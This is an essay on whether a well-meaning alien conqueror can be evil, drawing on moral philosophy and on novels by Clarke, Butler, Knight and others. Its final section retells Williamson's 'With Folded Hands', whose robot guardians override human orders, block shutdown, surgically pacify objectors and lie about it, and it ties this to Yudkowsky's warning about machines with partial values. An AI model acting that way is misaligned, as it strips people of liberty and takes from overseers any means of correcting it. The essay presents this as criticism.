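# Why an advanced alien species might be "evil" by human lights yet believe it is helping humanity

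## What would it mean for an alien that wants to help us to be evil?

The benevolent conqueror is a stock figure of science fiction. A powerful alien species governs or remakes humanity and sincerely believes that humanity is better off, while many of the humans call what it does evil. Philosophers have studied the same problem in doctors and governments. They ask whether an agent that means well can be evil, and if so, where it went wrong. Some also ask how to correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, for example, is to act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, where those wishes agree.

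A hypothetical alien species arrives with technology far beyond ours. Within twenty years it has ended war and infectious disease, and the average person lives to 110 in very little pain. It also forbids mountaineering, motorcycles and sailing out of sight of land, because people die doing these things. It bans campaigns against its own policies because it believes, from its reading of human history, that campaigns turn into wars. It confines anyone who keeps campaigning to a comfortable room, alone, for life. Nobody may emigrate from Earth, because they would lose access to its medicine. The species takes nothing from us and has devoted a great deal of its own resources to the project.

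The helper is the powerful species that acts on humanity for what it sincerely believes is humanity's good. Its intended good is the benefit as it would describe it, in this case the long, safe lives. Perceived good is how far the people affected judge the result to be a benefit. A mother whose child would have died of malaria rates it highly, while a sailor or a confined campaigner does not. Well-being is what makes a life go well for the person living it. It differs from both intended and perceived good, because the helper and the sailor could both be wrong about it. If the sailor's grandchildren think over what the helper did and approve of it, their approval is endorsement. Someone may object that it is only an adaptive preference, one they formed by adjusting to the treatment they got.

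To the people it governs, an alien that sincerely wants to help could look exactly like two other kinds of ruler. One pretends to care about our good but wants our labour or territory. The other is indifferent to us, and might stop our wars and ban rocket launches because explosions disturb its instruments. All three could issue identical edicts, but they would act differently if circumstances changed. The pretender would stop helping when it no longer benefited, and the indifferent power would lose interest once we were out of its way, but the helper would carry on even to its own detriment. This persistence is little comfort to the governed. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister (2020) observes in *Human Evil* that a victim can often buy off someone who is violent for gain, but that an idealist is much harder to compromise with. Baumeister adds that motives can be mixed, since some crusaders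 wanted adventure or money and many honestly believed they were doing God's work. The sincere helper is the hard case because its motives are as good as it says they are, so exposing them would not settle whether it is evil.

### Does evil require malice?

In its broad sense, "evil" covers even a toothache or a white lie. This section uses the narrow sense, which covers only the worst acts and agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013), the narrow sense applies only to moral agents, so a hurricane that kills thousands is not evil. An alien that deliberates about our good is presumably a moral agent. Philosophers disagree about what motives evil requires, if any, and whether a well-meaning alien could be evil depends on the answer.

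Hillel Steiner defines evil acts as wrong acts that give their doer pleasure. Other accounts require malevolence, or a desire to do wrong because it is wrong. Kant thought the worst kind of will was one that puts self-love above the moral law. The alien helper fits none of these descriptions, because it takes no pleasure in the harm it causes, believes it is doing right and gains nothing. If any of these accounts is correct, "evil helper" is close to a contradiction, though what the helper does may still be terribly wrong. Critics of Steiner's definition point out that it would exclude a killer who tortures without enjoying it and include a person who enjoys telling a white lie. Matthew Kramer's list of evil motives is wider and includes heartlessness and recklessness as well as sadism. A species that reorganises a planet on a guess about human psychology could be reckless even if it means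 well.

Eve Garrard focuses instead on what the evildoer fails to feel. Some reasons are weighty enough to cancel others. If a child is drowning in a shallow pond, for example, keeping your clothes clean is no longer a reason to stay out. Garrard's evildoer still cares about her clothes and is not moved at all by the child's need. Suppose, similarly, that the campaigner's need for human company is serious enough to cancel a small gain in public order, but doesn't move the helper at all. The helper would then be evil by Garrard's test, even if it were kind to humanity at large. The usual objection is that this test excuses too many people. Someone who feels a faint pull towards the child but walks on would not count as evil, and neither would a helper that feels some regret as it locks the door.

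On Todd Calder's account, an evildoer wants a victim to suffer significant harm, or wants something that cannot happen without that harm, for the sake of an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if achieving it, harm included, leaves things no better than giving it up and sparing the victim. The helper wants the campaigners isolated, and isolating them unavoidably harms them. Whether this is evil therefore depends on whether the peace was worth that harm, whatever the helper believes.

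Claudia Card's account, which takes atrocities as its model, most easily allows for a well-meaning evildoer. Card defined evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs" and deliberately left out the perpetrator's motives to focus attention on the victims. She told the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2001) that the wrongdoing can be negligent or reckless, and that the harm separates evil from ordinary wrongdoing. Her earlier definition used "culpable" instead of "inexcusable", a change that the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her second book, *Confronting Evils*, treats as small but significant. Beit-Arie (2024), in *Is Anthropogenic Climate Change Evil*, applies her broad definition to global warming and concludes that it is evil.

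Card counts a harm as intolerable when it makes life not worth living from the point of view of the person living it, and her examples include the loss of social contact. The alien's solitary rooms very likely meet that standard, but its ban on motorcycles almost certainly does not, however much people resent it. So the alien could be doing evil with one policy and merely wronging people with the other, even though its motive is the same for both.

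Hannah Arendt reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi camps, and found no monstrous purpose in him, only "sheer thoughtlessness". Her finding undercuts the assumption that great evil needs great hatred, but it fits the alien helper imperfectly, because the helper has thought about us a great deal. Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Rakshi Rath offer a better-fitting explanation in a 2008 paper listed by the Perpetrator Studies Network (2017). They argue that inhumanity is not thoughtless and that we need to explain how people come to celebrate it as virtue, and they propose a five-step model of how a group reaches that point.

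Almost everyone in this debate also agrees that an evil agent must be responsible for what it does and have no good excuse. The sincere helper's best defence is therefore ignorance. If a man fires into some bushes with no reason to think anyone is there, he is not to blame for the death of the person hiding in them. Susan Wolf extends this defence to ignorance of right and wrong. She imagines Jojo, a dictator's son who grows up with his father and learns to see nothing wrong with torture. She argues that we should not hold Jojo responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to judge otherwise. An alien whose whole species evolved to regard dissent as an illness seems to have a similar excuse.

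But ignorance excuses only those who are not to blame for it, a limit that goes back to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ways people keep themselves from an unwelcome truth, including failing to make inquiries that would reveal it and ignoring evidence they already have. The invented helper's ignorance is a weak excuse because it has banned dissent, and complaints from the governed are the best evidence it could have that its rule is doing harm.

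### How perpetrators and victims tell the same story

Baumeister writes that most people who commit evil acts do not regard those acts as evil. A summary of his book *Evil* at NCJRS, a US criminal justice library, lists his four root causes of evil: desire for material gain, threatened egotism, idealism and sadistic pleasure. Baumeister finds idealism in some ways the most disturbing of the four, and he attributes the worst death tolls of the twentieth century to people who thought they were doing what a utopia required. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence* reviews research on Americans, Nigerians and Israeli settlers, which indicates that people who see violence as a necessary means to a moral end can stop weighing whether it is useful.

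Even without grand ideals, victims and perpetrators remember an injury differently. Baumeister calls this the magnitude gap. The deed usually matters little to the perpetrator and enormously to the victim, as the blog post *a look at science of evil* (2019) explains. In *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, Stillwell and Baumeister (1997) found that merely identifying with one side of a story can produce such a difference. Participants read a story while identifying with either the victim or the perpetrator, then retold it in their own words. Both groups distorted it about equally, and more than a control group did, mainly by leaving out facts that did not suit their side. Those who identified with the perpetrator embellished the perpetrator's kind acts and the mitigating circumstances. Those who identified with the victim dwelt on how bad the offence was and played down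 anything good the perpetrator had done. The pattern held in all three studies, including one in which the researchers told some participants to be as accurate as possible.

A later experiment, *I and My Friends are Good People*, found a modest gap of the same kind for everyday rudeness. On a scale where higher scores are more favourable, people who imagined committing the rude act rated it 4.52 on average, while people who imagined being the target of it rated it 3.74.

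The offences were made up and the participants were human, so the results are not direct evidence about conquerors, let alone alien ones. But the direction of the errors carries over. The helper's history of its rule would dwell on cured children and the campaigners' history on locked doors, and both could be written in good faith. The victims in the 1997 studies were also no more accurate than the perpetrators. Perceived good is therefore imperfect evidence of whether the helper has done us good.

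### Three theories of well-being

A better measurement would need an account of what well-being is. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorted the proposed accounts into three kinds, and philosophers still use his classification.

On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. The invented ruler does very well by this standard, since it has removed most of the world's pain while causing some boredom and frustration. It does less well on the version Parfit prefers to discuss, in which an experience is better for you if you prefer it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric, but a helper that counted only pain would have drugged him. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give you whatever experiences you liked best, all of them illusory, without your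 ever knowing. If pleasant experience is the whole of well-being, the helper could plug everyone in and consider the job finished. Many people think this refutes hedonism, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing the theory so quickly.

According to desire-fulfilment theories, a life is better when it goes as the person wants. On this view, the helper's travel ban makes a would-be emigrant worse off, while a contented gardener who never wished to travel may be better off under the helper. Parfit shows that if we simply add up fulfilled desires, someone could benefit you by addicting you to a drug that gives no pleasure, provided that you wake each day with a fierce craving and an ample supply, and a ruler could treat a whole planet this way. His solution is to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, or a large part of it, and few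 people would prefer a life with the addiction. But this doesn't settle the case of the orphan monk, who has lived in a monastery since early childhood and declines work outside because he has no conception of what it would be like. People born under the helper's travel ban would be in much the same position. Some philosophers therefore appeal to what a person would want if fully informed. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving someone a thing they would want if informed, but do not want now, fulfils no desire they actually have. A helper that does this is relying on its own list of what is good for people, not on a desire theory.

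According to objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge and the development of one's abilities, and his examples of bad things include being manipulated and being deprived of liberty or dignity. The invented ruler does badly by this list, though the same policies pass the simplest hedonist test, so "it made us better off" and "it made us worse off" can both be sincere descriptions of the same facts. A well-known weakness of these theories is that they look élitist, because they define what is good for people regardless of what those people enjoy or want. Anyone can also draw up a list, and the helper may have its own with safety at the top.

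### Paternalism, moral realism and moral anti-realism

No theory of well-being settles what the helper may do. Someone could hold a very elitist list of what is good for people and still think it wrong to force anything on that list on another person. Paternalism is interfering with someone against their will, or without their consent, for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* covers interference that is either motivated or merely defended by a claim that the person will benefit, which would include the pretender's. The definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* is stricter and requires that the act be for the person's own good. By that standard, the sailing ban is paternalism towards the sailor, but locking up the campaigner to prevent a war mostly isn't paternalism, because it is meant to protect other people.

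According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists hold that "moral claims do purport to report facts" and that some of those claims are true. Robust moral realism, the form that matters for aliens, adds that their truth doesn't depend on what any human or alien thinks. If that is right, there is a fact about whether the solitary rooms are wrong, and either humans or the aliens could be mistaken about it.

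Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. Some think moral sentences do not state facts at all, and others think they make factual claims that are never true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes both positions from a milder dispute over whether moral facts are objective. An anti-realist can still call the alien evil and resist it, but cannot claim that it has overlooked a moral truth that holds independently of anyone's attitudes.

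### Where the gap could come from

When intended good and perceived good come apart, there are at least five places to look for the cause, and a single policy can have more than one of them. The ban on emigration could have come about in any of these ways:

- A mistake of fact. The helper believes that long spaceflight kills most humans, and it does not.
- An omitted value. It counted years of life and hours of pain, and never thought to count choosing where to live.
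- A real difference of values. It knows perfectly well how much we care about being free to leave, and gives that no weight, because nothing in its own way of life makes leaving matter.
- A lack of authority. It is right that emigrants would be worse off, and the decision was still theirs to make.
- A fault in our own judgment. The ban is good for us and the helper was entitled to impose it, but we dwell on the injury and leave out the benefits, as the readers who took the victim's side did in Stillwell and Baumeister's studies.

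Better information would correct the mistake of fact and might reveal the omitted value. It would not solve the problem if the alien already understands us and disagrees, or if it is correct about what is good for us but has no right to force it on us.

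## How do stories build a conqueror who means well?

Well-known stories about benevolent conquerors tend to share five features. The aliens know far more than we do, they keep their promises, and the human world was plainly bad before they arrived. Their plan also leaves out or overrides something people care about, and nobody may decline it. Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953) and Octavia Butler's Xenogenesis trilogy (1987–1989) have all five. Each feature affects how readers judge the aliens, and removing one can turn the same aliens into plain villains or harmless neighbours.

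### The five parts

*Childhood's End* begins with the difference in knowledge. Reinhold Hoffmann, a rocket engineer who is weeks away from sending a ship to the Moon, sees the alien fleet overhead and realises that the aliens are thousands of years ahead of him. After that, a human who disagrees with the aliens seems like a child arguing with a doctor, and readers are more willing to assume the aliens have reasons we can't follow. If the aliens knew no more than we do, we would judge their policies as we would a foreign government's.

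When alien rulers keep their promises, the easy objections to their rule disappear. The Portalist's *The 'Indifferent Stars' Control Earth in Arthur C. Clarke's Childhood's End* reprints an early argument between Stormgren, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and Alexander Wainwright, a clergyman who leads the Freedom League, a protest movement. Stormgren asks whether Wainwright can deny that the aliens have brought security, peace and prosperity. Wainwright admits that they have, so he has to rest his whole case on liberty. If they had not brought peace, his argument would have been much easier, and the novel would have been about fraud or incompetence.

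When the world was bad before the aliens came, anyone who objects to them looks like a defender of what they replaced. Clarke's aliens interrupt an arms race, and Butler's arrive after a war. If either species had landed on a peaceful, contented planet and issued the same orders, few readers would have given it the benefit of the doubt. The humans in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide*, by contrast, are already prosperous, and the aliens who want to improve them object to pain itself.

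The aliens' plan leaves out something people value, which gives readers a specific reason for unease. Clarke's aliens close off space, and Butler's prevent people from having fully human children. Without such an omission, we could complain only that nobody had asked us, but a plan that left out nearly everything would be ordinary tyranny. Writers usually withhold one very important good while providing real benefits, as Jack Williamson does in "With Folded Hands", where robots guard people so closely that they have nothing left to do.

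The plan is a conquest because humans can't refuse it. If the aliens offered peace and medicine to whoever wanted them, the sailor who hates the sailing ban could decline and go on sailing, and the worst criticism would be that the offer was hard to resist. When no one can refuse, even people who love the results never chose them. In the television series *Pluribus*, the option to refuse disappears in a stranger way, because those who have joined its contented shared mind don't want to leave it.

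### What the Overlords give and forbid

In *Childhood's End*, alien ships appear over all the major cities, and people call their crews the Overlords. They rule through the United Nations, let governments run most of their own affairs and need very little force. According to SparkNotes, a missile fired at one of their ships vanishes, and when South Africa refuses to end racial discrimination, they block out the sun there for half an hour. They deal with bullfighting in Madrid by making the crowd feel the bull's wounds. Readers who hate apartheid and bullfighting will probably enjoy these scenes, and may cheer for an unelected power before asking what else it might do.

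After about fifty years, the benefits are large: crime has almost vanished, everyone can read, and people work only if they want luxuries. Anyone can reach the other side of the planet within a day. In Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* (2013), Hank Greely quotes Clarke's estimate that sport takes up nearly a quarter of all human activity.

Greely also points out what people have lost. Most religion has gone, and science has declined because it seems futile to spend a lifetime looking for something the Overlords probably discovered ages ago. Nobody ordered the scientists to stop, and a helper reviewing its own rule could easily miss a harm that none of its decrees caused. Clarke compares the general mood to that of a cultured Indian under the British Raj, who could see the peace and prosperity but not what people might eventually lose in exchange. *Clarke's Utopian Vision* quotes the narrator's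 remark that in ending war, hunger and disease the Overlords "had also abolished adventure".

Some people set up an island colony called New Athens to recover a culture of their own, but it doesn't work very well. Samuelson (1973) points out in *Childhood's End: A Median Stage of Adolescence?* that even the artists there see no real value in what they make.

The most important prohibition is on travelling into deep space. In a speech summarised in LitCharts' *Childhood's End*, Karellen, the Overlord in charge of Earth, says that a human among the stars would be like a caveman in a modern city, and that the confusion could be fatal. He concludes that "the stars are not for man". At face value this is strict paternalism, like the sailing ban. But Jan Rodricks, a young physicist, later stows away on a supply ship, sees the Overlords' home planet and comes back alive, so the warning wasn't literally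 true. Samuelson suggests it may be true in another sense, since those who finally inherit the stars are hardly human.

### What they hide and whom they serve

The Overlords hide their bodies for fifty years. Karellen speaks to Stormgren from behind one-way glass, and when he finally appears in public he has horns, leathery wings and a barbed tail. The delay is defensible, since many people would have refused help from beings that looked like devils. The fleet is also partly a bluff, because only one of the fifty ships over the world's capitals is real and the rest are projections of it.

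What they conceal about their mission is harder to excuse. Samuelson traces how their story changes. At first they say they have come to stop us from destroying ourselves. Much later they reveal that the Overmind, a vast intelligence that has absorbed many other species, sent them to oversee a transformation of humanity. Then they admit they have also been studying the transformation for their own purposes. They came when they did because human research into psychic powers might eventually have harmed the Overmind.

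The Overlords may well be sincere. They envy humanity because it can join the Overmind and they never can, which suggests that they regard joining as a privilege. But Karellen calls himself "only a civil servant trying to administer a colonial policy", and says he had no part in shaping that policy. His best theory of the Overmind is that it is trying to grow. Nobody on Earth can question it, and the Overlords don't understand it. A kind official can faithfully carry out the orders of a master who cares nothing for us, and for most of the novel the people of Earth couldn't have told whether the Overmind cared.

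Humanity ends because its children, starting with those of one family on New Athens, develop psychic powers, stop responding to their parents and merge into a single mind. When the father in that family asks what to do about his children, an Overlord gently advises him to enjoy them while he can. The Overlords move the children to a continent of their own. No more human babies are born, many parents kill themselves, and New Athens destroys itself with a nuclear bomb. Rodricks returns to find he is the last man alive. The children convert the Earth into energy and leave, and he dies with the planet.

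It is unclear whether the children survive in the mind that leaves Earth. They may have gained something beyond our understanding, but if they don't survive, every child on Earth has died. Either way, the parents lose nearly everything they cared about. *Wow! Wait, What?* (2012) describes the plot as "man vs plan", with the plan winning completely. In the Stanford Law School post, Greely says the story reminds him of how colonisers sent indigenous peoples' children away to boarding schools, though he doubts that Clarke intended the parallel.

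Wainwright's objection looks stronger on a second reading. He focused on the wrong secret, mostly wanting Karellen to show himself, but he was right that people had handed over their future to someone whose purposes they didn't know. Clarke makes this easy to overlook by giving the case for liberty to a man who wants freedom "under God's guidance", and whom Samuelson considers a caricature of a true believer. Readers who sided with Stormgren in the early chapters did so partly because of who opposed him.

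### The Oankali rescue

Butler's humans owe the aliens much more than Clarke's do. In *Dawn*, the first book of the trilogy, Lilith Iyapo wakes alone in a cell 250 years after a nuclear war made the Earth uninhabitable. The Oankali, an alien species, had gathered the few survivors, kept them on their ship and set about repairing the planet. Clarke's humans could argue that they would have managed without help, but Butler's would have died out.

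The Oankali live by trading genes with the species they meet. Their third sex, the ooloi, can alter genetic material and build children from what their mates provide. The Oankali compare their need to interbreed to our need to breathe. In *Octavia Butler's Xenogenesis Trilogy*, the biologist Slonczewski (2006) finds Butler's explanation of this need plausible. The Oankali are particularly attracted to our capacity for cancer, which they can use to reshape their own bodies. Their motives are therefore mixed, like those of Baumeister's crusaders, though they hide this less than the Overlords do.

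They also believe that humanity has a fatal defect, which is that we are both highly intelligent and hierarchical. The Oankali think that any species with both traits will use its intelligence to pursue its rivalries until it destroys itself. Their evidence is the war and what they read in our genes. If we are certain to kill ourselves, leaving us alone is like walking away from a dying patient, and mixing our genes with theirs could be called a treatment. If we aren't, the Oankali are preventing people from having human children because of a bad prediction.

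The Oankali make the survivors infertile. Those who accept an ooloi partner can have part-Oankali children, while those who refuse may live in an all-human village and grow old there without children. The Oankali can say that they force nobody to breed with them, and this is more or less true of the villagers. But those who hold out see their lives as meaningless, and some steal the more human-looking hybrid children to bring up as their own.

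Lilith doesn't get even that much choice. Humans rebelling against the Oankali plan kill her human partner, Joseph. Nikanj, the ooloi she has bonded with, then uses his stored genetic material to make her pregnant. When she protests that she isn't ready, Nikanj answers that she is, and that only her words reject the child. It is fond of her and can sense her body's chemistry far better than any human could, so it isn't simply inventing an excuse. But because it treats her "no" as poor evidence of what she wants, she has no way to refuse.

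In the second book, *Adulthood Rites*, people from one of the resisting villages kidnap Akin, Lilith's part-Oankali son, while he is an infant. The Oankali could retrieve him, but they leave him there for a long time so that he will learn to understand humans, and he loses the close bond he should have formed with a sibling. He concludes that humanity needs an Akjai, the Oankali name for a group that stays out of the mixing. The Oankali keep such a group of their own people, so he is asking them to give humans a protection they already value for themselves. They eventually change their minds and agree to make Mars barely habitable and restore the fertility of the humans who go there.

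The Oankali remain certain that the colony will destroy itself, so in their view they have agreed to help people do something suicidal. A strict Oankali paternalist would call Akin's reform the cruellest thing in the trilogy, though most human readers probably see it as the first decent thing the Oankali have done. Anyone who wants human children still has to leave Earth for a barely liveable planet. By the third book, *Imago*, the Oankali are also keeping the most violent of the remaining resisters unconscious on their ship as a store of genetic material.

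Butler never shows whether the Mars colony survives. Her interviews suggest she took the diagnosis fairly seriously. She began the trilogy when the Reagan administration was talking about "winnable" nuclear wars, and she wondered whether something was genetically wrong with people who could fall for that.

### Saviours or colonisers?

Critics disagree about the Oankali, and many who see them as colonisers focus on consent. Ploughshares' *Rape and the Ravages of Colonialism in Octavia E. Butler’s Dawn* asks what consent can mean in an oppressive culture and treats the trilogy as an extended allegory of colonialism. *Octavia Butler’s Dawn in the #MeToo Era* (2022) sets *Dawn* beside Koss's research, published the same year as the novel, which found that many women did not think of their own experiences as rape. Koss also found that most people did not realise that sex with someone who is unable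 to consent is rape. If people often fail to recognise rape, Lilith's later attachment to Nikanj is weak evidence that she agreed to what it did.

Cox's *Sparks from the Tail of a Comet* uses the phrase "genetic imperialism" and connects the novels to the Cold War. Gerry Canavan compares the humans' situation with Native American history. That comparison fits the Oankali better than it fits the Overlords, because the Oankali settle among the people they govern and raise a new population there.

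Other critics find something hopeful in the mixing. White (1993), in *The Erotics of Becoming*, notes that stories about evolution don't have to treat the loss of human pre-eminence with disgust and can present constant change as a good thing. On that view, the hybrid children are a new kind of people, and someone who mourns the pure human line may be attached to something that was always going to change. Goss and Riquelme (2007), in *From Superhuman to Posthuman*, ask whether the trilogy is dystopian or utopian. They have also argued that the third Oankali sex breaks down the division between male and female. *All of Space and Still in a Box* disputes this because the ooloi pair off with humans who are drugged and can neither consent nor fight back, and it argues that pushing people into a new arrangement doesn't free them from the old one.

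Some readers have mixed views of the aliens in Butler's Xenogenesis trilogy. *Dialogic Origins and Alien Identities in Butler’s XENOGENESIS* (Peppers, 1995) puts both "rescued" and "choice" in quotation marks, but calls the trilogy a story about a new beginning. A critic at The Hooded Utilitarian likes *Dawn* best of Butler's books because its colonisers are "both repulsive and sympathetic".

Much of this disagreement remains even though everyone accepts that the Oankali saved the survivors' lives and made them infertile. The hopeful readings are mainly about what the mixing produces, while the colonial readings are mainly about who got to decide. Both could be right, since the hybrids might have wonderful lives even if Lilith was wronged. Neither camp can easily use the rescue to settle the matter, because saving someone's life doesn't normally entitle the rescuer to decide whether that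 person has children.

### Three more liberators

The aliens in *The Monitors*, a 1969 film comedy, inspire much less awe than Karellen. They are polite men in bowler hats who set up a government and police force to save humanity from its own terrible impulses, and they try to win people over with testimonials and irritating jingles. According to Gizmodo's *Alien Invaders Who Conquer the Earth to Protect the Universe*, people like the cleaner streets and the drop in crime but won't put up with a ban on politics, sex and violence, so they throw the Monitors out. Corrupt humans then take over and oppress them instead. The ending challenges the assumption that people are better off once they govern themselves. The film also shows how much Karellen gains from being mysterious, since the Monitors' aims are not very different from his and hardly anyone is tempted to defer to them.

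The conquerors in Fonda Lee's *Exo* (2017) justify themselves by pointing to someone worse. The Mur Commonwealth has made Earth a colony, causing mass casualties, and claims to be protecting it from the Rii, who would strip the planet for raw materials. *Alien Overlords* (Nicoll, 2021) drily notes that the Mur, at least, agree the conquest was for the best. The Rii are real, and a successful human rebellion might be a catastrophe. The Mur therefore have a stronger argument than a protection racket does, but it justifies only as much control as the defence requires. An alliance might also have kept the Rii away, so the Mur would have to explain why they needed a colony.

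In William Tenn's "The Liberation of Earth" (1953), two rival powers, the Dendi and the Troxxt, take turns freeing the planet from each other. Each persuades the humans that the other is the oppressor, and each new liberation leaves less of the Earth intact, with Australia burned to ash at one point. James Wallace Harris, in Classics of Science Fiction's *“The Liberation of Earth” by William Tenn* (2021), notes that the Korean War inspired the story, and sees a second target in science fiction's own hope that a wise galactic federation will welcome us as equals. The promised benefit never arrives, so the reader has nothing to weigh against the damage, and by the end it hardly matters whether either side believes its own speeches.

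### Why a cookbook ends the argument

Damon Knight's "To Serve Man" (1950) begins almost exactly as *Childhood's End* does. The Kanamit arrive with a promise to bring us the peace and plenty they enjoy. They supply cheap power, abundant food, and a device that suppresses explosions. As a result, there are no "more standing armies, no more shortages, and no unemployment", as quoted in Science Fiction Ruminations' *Book Review* (2023). The narrator, a translator at the United Nations, trusts them. His colleague Grigori doesn't believe in disinterested kindness and learns their language to find out what they want. A Kanamit book that seems to be called *How to Serve Man* reassures them both until Grigori translates the first paragraph and finds that it is a cookbook.

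After that, nobody has to debate the ethics of Kanamit rule. The power and the food were real, but the aliens were fattening humans to eat them. The apparently difficult trade between liberty and prosperity was a trick, and the only remaining problem is how to escape. Exposing the Kanamit works so well because their good reputation rested entirely on what they seemed to want.

The Overlords also lied, more than once, but discovering their lies has a different effect. Their first story hid a plan that they may sincerely have considered the best thing that could happen to a species. Learning about the Overmind gives a reader more to argue about, including whether the children gained anything and whether the parents had a right to know. The Oankali hide even less. They tell Lilith early on that they intend to interbreed with humans, and she can know exactly what they believe and still have all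 her objections.

So a lie settles the question only if it hides that the aliens never cared about our good. The Oankali do care, so in their case the question stays open.

### What a story can't establish

An author can decide that the aliens mean well. At the end of *Childhood's End*, Clarke shows the alien Karellen alone, turning sadly away from the sight of our sun, and we believe in his regret because the narrator describes it. Stormgren, the only human who has ever spoken to Karellen, has just a voice behind a sheet of glass to judge by. After defending Karellen to Wainwright, he wonders whether he has really convinced himself.

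Kept promises don't reveal much about whether an alien means well. Until Grigori translates the book, the people in Knight's story have about the same evidence as the people in Clarke's. Suppose you think a sincere helper and a patient pretender are equally likely, and then peace arrives on schedule. A sincere helper would very probably have delivered it, say with 95 per cent probability, and a pretender who needed our trust would have been just as likely to, so the odds are still even. A hundred more kept promises of the same kind wouldn't change them. Only something a pretender would be reluctant to do, such as giving us the means to throw it out, could change the odds.

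Claims of foresight have the same problem. The Oankali claim that humans will always destroy themselves, and the Mur claim that the Rii would have come. A novelist can make such claims true, but a real conqueror would ask us to accept its account of what would have happened without it, and its takeover would have destroyed the best chance of checking. Samuelson argues that even in Clarke's novel, the Overlords' final explanation could be another deception or an honest misunderstanding, and that some of the novel's explanations are weak enough to make the narrator hard to trust. Clarke prefaced the paperback with a note that the opinions in the book were not the author's.

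Real empires have made similar claims, but with no narrator to confirm them. James Davis Nicoll introduces his list in Reactor, *SF Stories in Which Earth Is Liberated by an Alien Empire* (2019), by looking forward with heavy irony to the "uplifting benefits" that earlier empires brought to the Tasmanians, the Inca and the Ainu. A novel about a sincere and far-sighted conqueror is not evidence that such conquerors are common or that we could recognise one.

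Stories are better evidence about our own judgments than about aliens. Someone who says that colonial rule was wrong only because the colonisers were greedy can check whether they still object in Butler's trilogy, where the aliens are much less greedy and really do rescue people. This test is rough, because novels change many things at once and authors choose whom to make likeable. A reader who recoils from the Overlords may be reacting to the loss of liberty, the deaths of the parents or the Overlords' horns.

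## How can someone who wants our good make us worse off?

A helper can be honest, generous and well informed and still do terrible damage if its idea of our good leaves out something we care about. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" is the classic story about this mistake (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947; reprinted in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*, Moskowitz, 1966). A human engineer built the robot helpers in the story, but they come from another planet and the people they look after have no say over them, so they play the same part as an alien species.

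### From free trial to confinement

Underhill sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. He finds a new shop full of sleek black robots called humanoids, whose name plates read "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The humanoids call this the Prime Directive. The Central, an enormous brain on the planet Wing IV, controls them all.

The next morning a humanoid asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for the humanoids' service. It tells him he has no real choice, because human businesses are no longer necessary. Every household gets a free trial, and most of the town's businesses soon sign. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his own humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. Underhill refuses to sign, so the bank has him declared bankrupt in a court where the judges and lawyers already have humanoid assistants.

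His wife, Aurora, has meanwhile accepted the free trial and is delighted with it. The humanoid cleans, cooks, does her hair and gives their daughter Gay a music lesson. Then more humanoids arrive and rebuild the house with doors that only they can open. They remove anything that could hurt someone, including Aurora's sewing needles, their son's football and Underhill's tools. They forbid Aurora to cook or drive. They also take away her novels, because the characters are unhappy and in danger, and her sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life. When Underhill says bitterly that he supposes they will give him wooden blocks to play with, a humanoid offers him plastic ones, explaining that wood is hard and has splinters.

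Most of these reasons are true, since people do die in cars and cut themselves with knives. Gay chooses to give up her violin because she could practise all her life and never play as well as a humanoid.

The Underhills' elderly lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids after a war fought with his scientific discoveries had ruined Wing IV. He wanted machines that could save people from themselves, and for years he believed he had ended war, crime and poverty. Then a man burst into his office and tried to shoot him. The humanoids told Sledge that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis to make them happy under the Directive. They also operated on the gunman, who afterwards lay in bed grinning and whispering that he liked the humanoids.

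Sledge toured the planet to learn why the man had hated him, and found people sitting idle in luxury. The humanoids had forbidden most active sports, and had also forbidden science because laboratories can be dangerous. They rationed alcohol, supervised sex and kept every means of suicide out of reach. Sledge called the result "utter futility" and thought it was worse than war or poverty.

### Why nobody can appeal

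Sledge tried to rewrite the Directive and couldn't. Because he trusted machines more than people, he had designed the Central to resist all human interference, including his own. He did have a personal immunity, an order that no humanoid could touch him or come near him unless he asked. The humanoids overrode it as soon as he threatened the Directive, and exiled him.

In Two Rivers, Sledge and Underhill secretly build a weapon to destroy the Central from 109 light years away. It fails because the humanoids have shielded the Central. They had known about the project and let Sledge finish because they wanted the device as a source of power. Sledge collapses and gives up his immunity. When Underhill visits him in hospital the next day, he is bandaged and cheerful, and has no idea that he made the humanoids. One of them says it has cured him of a brain tumour that made him irrationally believe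 he disliked the Directive. Underhill knows this is a lie, but he is terrified, and on the way home he insists that he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation.

Complaining is useless because the humanoids treat a complaint as a symptom. One tells Underhill that he lacks "discrimination of good and evil" and proved it by trying to break the Directive. On that reasoning, nobody who objects to the Directive is fit to judge it. The humanoids also operate on people who keep objecting, so they can accurately say that people protest only at first.

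The word "obey" in the Directive does little to protect people, because the humanoids disobey any order that would expose someone to harm, and almost everything people want to do carries some risk.

### Ten values out of hundreds

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses Williamson's robots as an example of a helper that protects life and prevents pain but gives no weight to liberty. He asks us to imagine human values as a long sum, U1 + U2 + ... + U245, with a term for each of the many drives in human psychology. Suppose someone gives a powerful machine ten commandments, and it somehow acquires rough versions of the first ten terms. The errors in those ten will cause some trouble, but the missing terms, U11 to U245, will cause much more, because the machine will sacrifice any amount of them for a tiny gain in the ten it has.

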